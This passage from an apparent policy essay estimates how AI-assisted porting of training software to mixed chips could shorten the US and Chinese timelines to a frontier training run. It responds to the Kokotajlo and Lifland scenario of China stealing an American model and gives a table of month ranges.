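Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to remove much of China's hardware disadvantage. In their story, China's mixed chips and unfamiliar software at first make training slow and prone to failure. Then China steals an American model that can do research engineering, and "within a month or so" its project uses its chips almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs. They reason that solving such problems mostly takes effort and testing, which AI can supply. That is plausible for writing kernels and finding bugs, and AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. But nobody has published a comparable result for a frontier training run on mixed chips.

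If AI cut porting time to half a month to two months in both countries, the time before the run would change as follows for a lead lab.

| Conditions | US, before and after the change | China, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politics | 8–30 months, no change | 6.5–31 months, falling to 6.5–28 |
| Emergency | 3–13 months, falling to 3–12 | 3.5–15 months, falling to 2.5–12 |

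The United States would save almost no time, because it would still have to wait for security clearances. China would save up to three months and, in an emergency, could start a run at least as quickly as the United States. China's slowest remaining step would then be taking chips from their owners, which AI can't speed up much.

China could get this help without stealing a model, since its own models are close to the American ones and many are free to download. But even if an AI system writes a new kernel in an hour, testing whether it works at full scale can take days on thousands of chips. Those tests would need the same chips the project was trying to free.
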